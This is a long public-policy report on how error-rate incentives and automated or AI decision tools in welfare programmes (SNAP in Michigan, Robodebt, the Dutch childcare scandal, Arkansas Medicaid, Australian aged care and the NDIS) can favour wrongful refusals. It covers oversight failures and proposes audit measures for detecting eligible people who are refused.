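States decide who gets food stamps, but until now the federal government has paid the whole cost of the benefits. To check the states' accuracy, reviewers take a random sample of households that received benefits and work out what each should have received. They add the overpayments to the underpayments, ignoring very small ones, and divide by the total paid to the sample. Overpaying one family by $100 and underpaying another by $100 counts as $200 of error. The national error rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

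A family that the state has refused receives nothing, so it can't be in the sample used to calculate the state's error rate. States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), citing the Brookings Institution, notes that a wrongful rejection does not count as an error. A state's error rate rises if it pays an eligible family $100 too little, but not if it wrongly refuses the family's entire $300. The government measures wrongful refusals separately, but they don't affect what a state pays.

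The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax and spending law, made a high error rate far more expensive for states. Starting in fiscal year 2028, a state with an error rate of at least 6% must pay 5% of its SNAP benefits. Its share rises to 10% at an error rate of 8% and to 15% at 10%. At 2025 rates, 35 states would have to pay. Congress also let states with particularly high error rates delay the charge for up to two years. CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* points out that, for a time, a state could therefore be better off making more mistakes.

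The law also made careful checking more expensive for states. In October 2026 the federal share of administrative costs fell from half to a quarter, which will cost Michigan about $94 million a year, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan’s SNAP administration costs to jump $94 million* (2026).

### Refusing the doubtful claims

Suppose 1,000 households each apply for $300 a month. For the 800 with simple finances, the state's overpayments and underpayments add up to $9,600. The other 200 have irregular hours or several employers. Of those, 150 qualify for the full amount and 50 for nothing, but the state can't tell which without checking. If it checks, it finds 40 of the 50 that don't qualify.

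| Per month | Pay the 200 | Refuse the 200 | Check the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits paid | $300,000 | $240,000 | $288,000 |
| Errors that count | $24,600 | $9,600 | $12,600 |
| Measured error rate | 8.2% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| State's share of benefits | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Eligible households refused | 0 | 150 | 0 |

Refusing all 200 claims prevents $15,000 of wrongful payments but denies eligible families $45,000. It also produces the lowest error rate. Checking the claims would eliminate the state's share of benefit costs, as refusing them would, without harming anyone, but the state would have to pay three-quarters of the cost of the extra staff.

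A state could not openly refuse every doubtful claim, but it could ask those 200 households for another set of pay slips and close the cases of those who didn't send them in time. Some of the 50 ineligible households would drop out, along with some of the 150 eligible ones, and the measured error rate would probably fall.

### Michigan turns to AI

Michigan's SNAP payment error rate was 9.89% in 2025. A rate that high could cost the state about $300 million a year, according to *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026). One of the state's responses is the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), which uses AI and fixed rules to look for errors before a caseworker approves a case. A senior official told state senators in March that staff could review only a relatively small number of cases by hand, while the tool would scan every case.

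Blake reports that MiCARA reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 a case. If $300 million is a tenth of its benefits, Michigan pays out about $3 billion a year and would have to eliminate about $57 million of errors to get its error rate below 8%. At its early pace, the tool would find $600,000 a year, or perhaps a few million if each error would otherwise have continued for months. It could find more once it covers every case, but the state will still be looking for other ways to lower the rate.

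MiCARA could add capacity, since a caseworker makes every decision and any error she corrects before the first payment spares the family a debt later. But the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. A flagged family may face more questions, and the caseworker knows that approving a doubtful case could raise the error rate, while refusing it could not. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has asked for evidence that the tool works, because the branch sees "incentives to deny the benefits in error".

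Software companies have noticed the new demand. SAS, which sells a competing tool, said in its marketing that a "nice-to-have" had become a "must-have". Nevada spent about $1 million on the SAS tool, which the company says identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months. That figure leaves out underpayments, which also raise the error rate. The state says nobody wrongly lost benefits or waited longer because of the tool.

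The new work requirements add to the pressure. Software could use payroll records to confirm that someone works enough hours, without asking her for anything. It could also treat a missing record as proof that she doesn't, which would especially harm people who work irregularly or for cash. Only the first use reduces her burden, but either could lower the state's measured error.

SNAP enrollment is already falling. Rahman (2026), in *167K Michiganders fell off SNAP since last summer*, links Michigan's losses to the new work rules and extra paperwork. Santa Cruz (2026), in *More Than 770,000 Children Are No Longer Receiving SNAP Benefits*, found that at least 770,000 children nationwide have stopped receiving food stamps since the law passed, although lawmakers had not aimed the changes at children. In Massachusetts, the share of applicants who couldn't reach a worker on the state's phone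 line rose from 61% to nearly 81%. These figures don't show how many of the people who left were still eligible, or whether AI played any part.

### Savings that governments had already counted

Robodebt began with a savings forecast in Australia's 2015 federal budget, which counted on more than A$1.5 billion over about five years from new welfare compliance measures, or roughly A$300 million a year. At their old pace of 20,000 files a year, officers would have had to recover A$15,000 from each file to meet the forecast. The unlawful debts later averaged about A$4,100, so the department could meet the forecast only by raising far more debts than its officers could check.

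Once the government had budgeted for the savings, it had another reason to continue the scheme. Ministers who stopped it would have had to explain a gap in the accounts and find the money elsewhere.

The Dutch requirement that the fraud team cover its costs affected each case. Suppose a check cost €500 in staff time and found that a low-income family had left €80 of its childcare bill unpaid, as in the earlier example. If the tax authority reduced the benefit in proportion, it would recover €77 and lose €423 on the check. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it could demand €11,520. The team would normally have needed to find serious fraud to cover its costs, which is hard, but this rule made small mistakes profitable too. The requirement didn't create the rule, but it gave officials a financial reason not to question it.

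### The case for watching the money

Improper spending also harms the public. CMS cites an estimate that waste accounts for about 25% of American health spending, and an unnecessary back operation can also injure the patient. Levin-Scherz, a doctor who writes for employers about health coverage, argues that requiring advance approval for treatments without clear evidence of benefit can protect patients. For food stamps, the federal government argues that states make the mistakes and so should bear some of the cost. A state that pays nothing towards benefits has little financial reason to check claims carefully.

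These are good reasons to measure wrongful payments and make someone responsible for them, but they don't justify leaving wrongful refusals out of the calculation. WISeR's savings may also be smaller than its design suggests. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes accounted for most of the spending on the targeted services, and that spending on them had grown largely because of higher prices. Advance approval can reduce the number of treatments but not the price of each one.

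### Paying for correct decisions in both directions

A better contract would pay the company a fixed fee for each decision, whether it approves or refuses the claim. Clinicians who didn't know the original outcome would then decide a random sample of approved and refused claims again, including refusals that nobody contested. The company would lose money for each mistake they found.

The relative size of the deductions for wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals determines when a company should refuse a request. Suppose a wrongful approval costs it $100 and a wrongful refusal $400, and the sample is equally likely to catch either. If a request has a 30% chance of being valid, refusing it costs the company $120 on average (30% of $400) and approving it costs $70 (70% of $100), so the company should approve it. The break-even point is a 20% chance, where both cost $80. With equal deductions,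 it would be 50%. Under WISeR's formula, by contrast, the company expects to earn at least as much by refusing a request as by approving it, however strong the request is, apart from the cost of the reviews and the risk that CMS will step in.

The contract would need a few other terms.

- **Missing documents:** the company must ask for a missing document before it refuses a request.
- **Delays:** the company loses part of its fee for each day a decision is late, so that it can't avoid a refusal on its record by leaving the request unanswered.
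- **Exemptions:** CMS, not the company, decides which doctors no longer need approval.

Even under a fixed fee, a company can increase its profit by spending less time on each request. The expected deductions for mistakes must therefore exceed what it would save through careless work. Clinicians will disagree about some treatments, so the contract should deduct money only for clear mistakes.

Congress could correct the food stamp measure in a similar way by adding wrongly refused benefits to both the errors and the total. In the earlier example, the state that refused all 200 doubtful claims would then have $54,600 of errors on $285,000, a rate of 19.2% instead of 4.0%. The error rates for paying and for checking those claims would stay the same. The state would owe 15% of its benefits, or $36,000 a month, if it refused the claims, and $30,000 if it paid them all. Checking them would be cheapest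 as long as the extra staff cost less than $30,000 a month.

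## Why did human reviewers, appeals and watchdogs not stop these systems?

A wrongful refusal saves an agency money only if nobody corrects it. Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Arkansas all had courts, a way to appeal, and officials who could look at a file. Australia and the Netherlands also had an ombudsman. Several of these people spotted the problem years before it ended.

### What a reviewer can do with a flagged file

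In Michigan, investigators handled many of the computer's fraud findings and still let through thousands that the agency later reversed.

Dutch officials had a different problem: they knew that the risk model had given a file a high score, but not why. An official who knew that the score was high because of the distance between a family's home and its nursery could have checked the address and moved on. Without that information, she had to search the whole file for something wrong, and under the recovery rules even a missing signature counted. The check therefore tended to confirm the flag, even when the model had flagged the file for a bad reason.

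A backlog makes this worse. Suppose an official receives 60 flagged files a day and a proper check takes 40 minutes. In eight hours she can check 12, and she will probably sign the other 48 because the computer flagged them.

Automation bias is people's tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion and overlook the evidence against it. Qazi and colleagues tested it in 2025 on 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had training in AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

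Automation bias may have less to do with machines than its name suggests. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave people a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and people followed both about equally. In the second experiment, people followed the advice more readily when it fitted an ethnic stereotype, whatever its source. This pattern did not appear in the third, with 1,345 civil servants, but that experiment took place shortly after the childcare scandal, when officials had good reason to be careful.

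Reviewers can also improve on a machine. In Colorado's trial, adjudicators who edited the model's draft questions produced clearly better questions than the model did alone. But they had no backlog, and they saw the model's whole draft instead of a score.

Sometimes the law provides for a human reviewer but the software leaves out that step. In 2022 Australia gave staff more discretion over whether to cut off a jobseeker's payment for missing a required activity. For more than two years afterwards, the largely automated system that applied the penalties left out the step where staff would use that discretion, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) notes that the two agencies responsible accepted the recommendations in the resulting report.

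### Nobody could explain the Arkansas algorithm

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid would get. The state then had them fill in a questionnaire, and an algorithm turned the answers into a weekly allowance. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, as The Verge reported in 2018. The nurse who assessed her could not change the result.

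Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios that thousands of people lost hours. He said the state had not projected how large the cuts would be and for more than a year and a half had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically". De Liban says he eventually worked it out himself. This is one side's account of the lawsuit, but the case did reveal that the software had handled cerebral palsy wrongly.

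Without an explanation, a person whose care hours fall can't tell whether the nurse ticked the wrong box, the software has a bug or the state has chosen a harsher rule. Each calls for a different complaint, and only the first is likely to come up in an ordinary appeal. An official who can't explain the result can't tell either, so she has no grounds for correcting it.

Robodebt's method, by contrast, was simple enough to explain in two sentences. The department just didn't put them in its letters.

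### Five years of warnings

An appeal can correct the decision in one person's case without changing the rule behind it. In both Australia and the Netherlands, officials received legal warnings, rulings or critical reports well before they changed course.

| Date | Warning or ruling | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Australian government lawyers advise that averaging a year's pay does not fit the benefits law | The government adopts the scheme in 2015 |
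| March 2017 | An Australian tribunal member rules that averaging does not prove a debt | The department keeps averaging |
| March 2017 | A lawyer inside Toeslagen advises it to compensate parents at one childminding agency | Her managers set the advice aside |
| April 2017 | Australia's Ombudsman criticises Robodebt's letters and website | Ministers cite the report in the scheme's defence |
| August 2017 | The Dutch Ombudsman calls the treatment of those parents disproportionate and recommends compensation | The parents wait more than two years for it |
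| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice says averaging is unlawful | The department that asked for it leaves it as a draft |
| October 2019 | The highest Dutch administrative court abandons the all-or-nothing rule | Toeslagen can reduce benefits in proportion |
| November 2019 | Australia settles a Federal Court case it expects to lose | Averaging stops |

The 2014 advice came from the department responsible for the benefits law. But the proposal that reached cabinet included an assurance that the law did not need to change, so ministers who might have hesitated did not know the scheme was unlawful.

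The tribunal member was Terry Carney, a law professor, who reached the same conclusion in several cases in 2017. His rulings bound the department only in those cases, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. If the department had appealed and lost, a higher level of the tribunal would have published the decision, and any other claimant could have learned that averaging was unlawful. The department did not appeal or change its method.

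The Ombudsman could have raised the legal question publicly in April 2017. His report instead focused on whether the department treated people fairly, and it accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. But the department had too little information to know whether a debt existed. The Royal Commission later concluded that officials had misled the investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission covered the episode in about 40 pages of a 2026 report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred for investigation.

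In the Netherlands, parents could appeal, but the courts were part of the problem. The highest administrative court, the Council of State, had accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law, so even evidence that a parent had left only €80 unpaid supported Toeslagen's case against her. In a 2021 review, the district courts acknowledged that their judges had mostly followed this reading, sometimes against their own sense of fairness. In its own review that year, the Council of State conceded that it had kept to the strict reading too long. It had changed its interpretation in October 2019 without any change in the wording of the law. Toeslagen could have asked for a milder interpretation years earlier, or parliament could have written one into the statute.

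Sandra Palmen was the Toeslagen lawyer who wrote the March 2017 advice, which became public only in 2020. She is now the state secretary in charge of compensating the parents.

Neither the Dutch nor the Australian ombudsman could order an agency to do anything. The Dutch ombudsman correctly identified the injustice but couldn't end it. The Australian ombudsman missed the main point, so his report made the scheme look safer than it was.

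### What the lawsuits achieved

Lawsuits did more than any other safeguard, but most took years. In Michigan, people accused of fraud sued the agency in federal court in April 2015. That August, the agency stopped issuing fraud findings made by computer alone, 22 months after it started. Robodebt took longer to stop, but the change in Michigan still came too late for the people the agency had already accused.

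Getting money back took much longer. A separate group sued in state court in 2015, and the agency argued that they had missed a six-month deadline for giving notice of their claim, counting from the date it decided that a person had committed fraud. Many people had not seen that decision, because the agency had put its questions and notices in online accounts they no longer used. An appeals court accepted the agency's argument in 2017. In April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court reversed that ruling, holding that the six months began only when the state took someone's wages or tax refund.

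The case returned to the same court to decide whether people could claim damages from the state for breaching its constitution. In July 2022 the judges ruled four to three that they could. If one judge in the majority had voted the other way, people might have received only their refunds. The $20 million settlement followed within months.

Arkansas's recipients won sooner, but on narrower grounds. In May 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. The judge did not have to decide whether 32 hours was enough for someone with cerebral palsy, and the state could still introduce another formula if it followed the proper procedure. Arkansas later adopted a different assessment system.

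A court can weigh only the evidence the parties bring, so an agency can limit the damage by settling early. Australia's government did this in the first Robodebt settlement, before the Royal Commission published the internal documents.

### Rights to notice, a hearing and a human

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to fair procedure requires a state to offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments. Ho and colleagues quote the court's concern for "uninterrupted provision" to eligible people, since a refund six months later doesn't feed a family in the meantime.

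Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court held that disability benefits could stop before a hearing. It weighed what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Suppose a wrongful cut does $2,000 of harm to a household, and a phone call before each cut would prevent five wrongful cuts for every hundred calls. Each call is then worth $100, and an agency should make it if it costs less. Judges don't usually do this calculation explicitly, and they rarely could, because agencies seldom measure how often they are wrong.

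The *Mathews* judges had the parties' estimates of how often officials reversed a decision, which ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that people appealed at one stage. The court thought the lower figure was more relevant, but that figure makes a bad procedure look accurate if few wronged people appeal.

In Michigan, the Constitution required notice and a chance to respond the whole time the computer was issuing fraud findings, but this right did not ensure that people were informed. The computer's procedure treated a notice in an abandoned online account as sufficient, even though no one saw it there.

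European law addresses automation more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions include decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a government can still automate benefits decisions if its parliament passes such a law.

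How far the article reaches depends on the meaning of "solely". If any official's signature took a decision outside the article, an agency could avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". Europe's data protection regulators therefore say that a token gesture doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits agency whose officials nearly always follow a risk score. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in a 2025 law, though people can still contest such a decision and ask for a human to intervene.

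In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them, and that a formula alone isn't enough. Arkansas would have struggled to provide such an explanation.

These rights mostly help people who know about them and are prepared to use them. Article 22 also does not cover a bad rule that an official applies by hand, which was how most Dutch parents came to owe the full benefit.

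### Assessors who can't overrule the tool

Australia has moved in the other direction, by taking discretion away from the officials who meet claimants. Since July 2024, assessors have entered their findings about older people who need care in the Integrated Assessment Tool. Its algorithms set each person's funding level and, for care at home, their priority in the queue. Under the law that took effect in November 2025, assessors can't change a result they think is clinically wrong. Emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show senior officials settling their "dot points on override" in mid-October 2025, just over two weeks before the law took effect.

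The department insists that the tool is a set of fixed rules and not AI, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, but that distinction makes little difference to an older person who gets too little help.

Money for aged care is limited, and the department says that standard rules share it out consistently and equitably. If assessors could raise a result, people with a lenient assessor or persuasive relatives might get more than others with the same needs. Since the government funds a fixed number of places, any extra help would partly mean less for other people. The government has released 32,000 new places for care at home this financial year, on top of 83,000 the year before, according to Aged Care Insite.

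The system makes aged care assessments more consistent but not faster, because an assessor still has to visit. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. The department pays for a skilled assessor's visit but doesn't collect the assessor's opinion of the result, though doing so would cost almost nothing.

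Applying rules consistently can also repeat the same errors. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has blamed wrong results on what assessors enter. Its writer objects that the department also forbids assessors to correct the tool. The department could be right about some cases, and a review can then fix the entry. But if the scoring is at fault, entering the same answers again will produce the same result.

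People had requested 834 reviews by March 2026, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission to parliament by a technology institute at the University of Technology Sydney. The Aged Care Guide gives outcomes, apparently for 541 of the requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
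| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on, which was 24% of all 541 requests for review. Neither figure is the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review usually have a reason to dispute the decision. The largest group withdrew their requests. Some may have received a new assessment, and others may have given up.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on October 26, 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He called the tool a "technological black box", although the department had published information about one of its algorithms earlier that month. He also found that the department had not met two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations. One was to explain automated decisions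 in plain language, publish the rules and offer a route to review. The other was to have a body audit such decisions.

The department answered that it had run 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and used more than 200,000 completed assessments to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations covered earlier versions of the tool and an earlier law. He did not test whether the results were clinically right, so nobody outside the department knows how often the tool is wrong.

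He recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms to report in the first half of that year. An opposition bill to restore the override passed the Senate in 2026, but the government moved to shut down debate on it. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee called for immediate legislation in late November, and points out that an override would not repair the scoring. An override would still protect some people while the department repaired the scoring, and a record of overrides would show where to start.

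### Disability plans from a fixed method

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled Australians, is planning a similar change. Guardian Australia (2025) reported from an internal briefing that a computer program would generate participants' plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. Participants have largely relied on reports from their own health professionals to argue for funding. Under the new system, agency staff will interview them for one to three hours, according to SBS, and a set method will turn the assessment into a budget. The minister, Jenny McAllister, said this would be "fairer, more consistent" and easier for participants. She has a point, since people who can afford several specialists' reports have an advantage over those who can't.

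In late 2025 agency executives told senators that most participants would no longer be able to contest their total funding before an outside body, according to CathNews. *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning*, a January 2026 fact sheet from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, says that the route stays the same, with an internal review and then the Administrative Review Tribunal. Both can be true, because a participant may still bring her case to the tribunal, but if the rules fix the calculation, the tribunal may have little to decide except whether the agency followed them. Dutch parents who appealed before October 2019 were in much the same position.

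Parliament passed a wider NDIS law on August 19, 2026, according to NDIS (2026). Brennan and colleagues had criticised the version introduced in May, which would have let the agency's head automate decisions that involve discretion or judgment, a power for which they knew of no precedent in Australian law. They accept automation where a decision turns on a plain fact, such as whether a name is in a citizenship database, or where automated discretion clearly benefits the person. They object to using a computer to assess how much help someone needs when officials have little power to substitute a better answer. They add that the government consulted on a general law for automated decisions in late 2024, as the Royal Commission had proposed, but had published nothing further by May 2026.

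A smaller protection takes effect on December 10, 2026, when organisations must start disclosing in their privacy policies if they use personal information in computer programs that make, or substantially help to make, decisions with significant effects on people. Barrett stresses in *AI in the NDIS* that this duty does not require organisations to stop using such systems.

After consulting disabled people and their families, the government postponed the new plans from mid-2026 to April 1, 2027, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules public consultation on new framework planning*. In August, the department asked the public in *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026) when a participant should get a replacement assessment, and promised details of the budget calculation later in the year, after more testing. If replacement assessments are hard to get, a participant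 whose interviewer misjudged her needs could win at the tribunal only by showing that someone broke the rules.

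## Which records show that eligible people are being refused?

Australia's Ombudsman criticised the aged care tool without testing whether its results were clinically right. Appeal bodies see only the cases that people bring to them, but an auditor with access to an agency's records can also check the cases that nobody contested. The auditor should start by setting aside the figures that agencies usually publish.

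### Backlog, throughput and cost per claim

Paying a claim and refusing it both shorten the backlog by one, which is why Tool A and Tool B cleared the same queue in the earlier example.

Wrongful refusals can raise throughput, the number of decisions in a given period. If an office refuses a family over a missing pay slip, refuses it again over an unsigned form and approves its third application, the office records three decisions, but only one family gets its money, two months late. An office can detect this by linking repeat applications and counting households as well as decisions.

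Cost per claim can mislead even after a correction for mistakes. Suppose an agency spends $2 million on 100,000 correct decisions, or $20 each. It then buys software that automatically refuses 40,000 of the next 100,000 claims, 20,000 of them wrongly, and its costs fall to $1 million. Each decision now costs $10, or $12.50 if only the 80,000 correct ones are counted, so the agency still looks more efficient. Its accounts leave out what the 20,000 wrongly refused families lost, which at $300 each comes to $6 million in the first month.

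### Six measures that can tell the systems apart

| Measure | Formula | Data source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal rate | Wrongful refusals ÷ refusals re-decided | Random sample of refusals, with new evidence from claimants | Reviewers can't reach everyone |
| Balance of errors | Wrongful refusals ÷ wrongful payments | The same sample, plus a sample of approvals | Hides the number of errors |
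| Procedural share | Refusals for a missed step ÷ all refusals | Reason codes in case records | Some of these people did not qualify |
| Drop-out rate | Abandoned forms and withdrawn claims ÷ forms started | Website, phone and case logs | Some people leave on learning that they don't qualify |
| Time to decision | Share of claims decided within 30, 60 and 90 days, for each triage path | Dates in case records | Claimants cause some of the delay |
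| Take-up | Recipients among people whom linked records show to be eligible ÷ all such people | Tax, payroll and benefit records | Records miss some of the poorest |

The balance of errors is the number of claims wrongly refused divided by the number wrongly paid, after each sample is scaled up to the whole caseload. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 3,000 claims a month and wrongly pays 1,500, a ratio of 2. With new software, it wrongly refuses 6,000 and wrongly pays 1,000, a ratio of 6. Officials could truthfully announce that improper payments had fallen by a third, even though wrongful refusals had doubled. A tool that adds capacity should reduce at least one kind of error without increasing the other. Both counts should appear beside the ratio, because 30 errors against 10 gives the same ratio as 30,000 against 10,000.

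### How to re-decide 400 refusals

1. List every denial, cut, freeze and debt from a fixed period, directly from the case system. A summary prepared by managers may leave some out, as California's weekly reports left out refusals over paperwork.
2. Draw 400 at random and mix in some approved claims, so that reviewers can't assume that the agency refused every file.
3. Give each file to an experienced official who did not work on it, with the original decision and any risk score removed.
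4. Contact the claimant, ask for whatever is missing and establish the facts as they stood on the date of the decision.
5. Record separately whether the person was entitled, whether the stated reason was correct, and whether the notice was clear and on time.
6. Pay the people whom the agency wrongly refused.

The fourth step takes the most work, but the audit depends on it. If a pay slip is missing from the file, a refusal for not providing one will look correct, and only the claimant can tell the reviewer that she sent it twice.

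For a sample of n refusals with an error rate of p, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). With 400 refusals and an error rate of 50%, that is 4.9 percentage points.

| True error rate | 100 refusals | 400 refusals | 1,600 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±4.3 points | ±2.1 points | ±1.1 points |
| 20% | ±7.8 points | ±3.9 points | ±2.0 points |
| 50% | ±9.8 points | ±4.9 points | ±2.5 points |

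A sample of 400 refusals is enough whether an agency refuses 20,000 people or two million, because the total hardly affects the sample's accuracy. If half of all refusals were wrong, a sample of 400 would show an error rate below 40% only about three times in 100,000. The agency should draw a new sample every quarter, because claims can change and a single round of tests like Wisconsin's can't show those changes.

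Some claimants will have moved or will not answer. If reviewers finish 320 of the 400 cases and find 64 wrongful refusals, the rate among finished cases is 20%. The rate for the whole sample would be 16% if the agency was right about all 80 unfinished cases, and 36% if it was wrong about all of them. The published result should include this range, since the people who are hardest to reach may also be the ones who struggled most with the process.

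The overturn rate counts only people who appealed, so it missed most of Tool B's wrongful refusals. It can also fall when the agency's decisions haven't improved. Suppose an agency moves appeals to a phone line that it rarely answers, and successful appeals drop from 1,000 to 200 for every 10,000 refusals. The rate falls from 10% to 2%, even if half of all refusals were wrong throughout. Reviewing a random sample of refusals would have shown that about 50% were wrong in both periods.

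Someone outside the agency should draw the sample and re-decide part of it. The Food and Nutrition Service, the branch of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) that oversees food stamps, learned this when it inspected the states' own checks on payment errors. Its *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023) reports that the Service could validate only 11 state systems for 2015 and found problems in the other 42. More than half of the states had used committees to discuss and reduce errors before reporting them. Some had labelled cases incomplete to keep errors out of the count. Eight states later settled federal allegations that they had biased their results.

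Federal re-review still changes the error rates that states report. In 2023 it raised Delaware's payment error rate from 13.88% to 22.80%, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025).

### What the 44% in American food stamps means

Every month, each American state reviews a random sample of households whose food stamps it has denied, suspended or ended. Federal reviewers then check part of that sample. These reviews produce the case and procedural error rate, or CAPER, which rose from 23% in 2016 to 43.81% in the 2024 fiscal year. State rates ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

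This rate counts any fault in the decision, notice, procedure or timing, so it is not the share of people wrongly refused. Some sources confuse the two. Magesh and colleagues call 44% of food stamp denials "incorrect", and FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger campaign group, writes that states with rates above 50% have wrongly cut off or denied more than half of eligible applicants and participants. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the 2023 figure of 44.5%.

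| Fault, 2023 fiscal year | Share of reviewed refusals |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate decision | 17% |
| Notice inaccurate, unclear or without required wording | 22% |
| Notice never sent | 7% |
| Notice late | 4% |
| Decision carried out late | 13% |

These shares add up to more than 44.5% because one refusal can have several faults. Roughly three in five of the faulty refusals had a problem with the notice, timing or procedure but no established error in the decision itself. Such faults can still cause an eligible family to lose its benefit. The 7% who received no notice may not have known there was a decision to appeal.

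The wrongful refusal rate may be lower or higher than 17%. It may be lower because the federal review form asks whether the recorded reason was accurate, and a household refused for the wrong reason might have been ineligible for another. It may be higher because some wrongful refusals pass review. FRAC points out that when an applicant can't get through to a caseworker for the interview, the state can record a failure to complete the interview, and reviewers treat the denial as proper. Missouri's unanswered phone line would therefore have produced many refusals that reviewers would count as correct, and an auditor needs the fourth step above to find them.

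The payment error rate is no substitute for the case and procedural error rate (CAPER). In 2023, Utah and Wisconsin had almost the same payment error rate (5.09% and 5.15%), but a year later Utah's CAPER was 67.15% and Wisconsin's was 18.14%. The federal government requires a corrective plan from states whose CAPER is above the national average, so in 2024 a state could have faults in 43% of its refusals and not need one. Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Federal Fiscal Year (FFY) 24 FoodShare Quality Control Data* (2025) puts both error rates and the timeliness rate in one short presentation, a good format for other agencies to copy.

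For unemployment insurance, federal and state teams audit a random sample of eligibility decisions each quarter, checking whether officials applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. A decision passes if it scores at least 95 points out of 100, and the Department of Labor expects 75% to pass. The sample includes both approvals and refusals, so an agency could pass overall while handling refusals poorly. An auditor should therefore split the scores by outcome. The department also has states reinvestigate separate samples of refused claims, which comes closer to showing whether eligible people are being refused.

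### Refusals for a missed step

An agency's reason codes for refusals are the quickest place to look for a barrier. In Los Angeles in 2018 and 2019, the county approved 43.5% of food stamp applications, according to NBER's *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*. It refused 33.7% for a missed interview and 8.3% for missing proof of income, but found only 6.5% ineligible. Other reasons accounted for the remaining 8%.

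After the pandemic, states resumed checking who still qualified for Medicaid, and more than 25 million people lost coverage. KFF counted 69% of the disenrollments as procedural, meaning that the state ended coverage without finding the person ineligible. Some of these may not have been wrongful, because someone who had found a job with health insurance might reasonably have ignored the renewal form.

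Three checks help to estimate how many people behind such figures were entitled.

Auditors can calculate the share of people refused on procedural grounds who are approved again within, say, 90 days. In *Program Recertification Costs*, Homonoff and Somerville (2019) studied food stamp recipients who had to complete a renewal interview by the end of the month. People with interviews scheduled at the end of the month were 20% less likely to renew than those scheduled at the beginning, because they had less time to fix a problem. Most of the people who lost benefits for this reason later reapplied successfully. Interview dates are unrelated to need, so auditors should also check whether other irrelevant factors, such as the office or the day of the week, predict refusal.

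**Renewal records can show this when people's eligibility is unlikely to have changed.** *SNAP Work Requirements, Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Cook, Cox and East, 2026) uses one state's records. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' summary of the research, *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, reports that the state refused 32% of renewals for procedural reasons. People with no earnings, who were very likely still eligible, fared no better than others. The overall denial rate was 65% when work requirements applied and 60% when they did not, and procedural refusals accounted for the whole difference.

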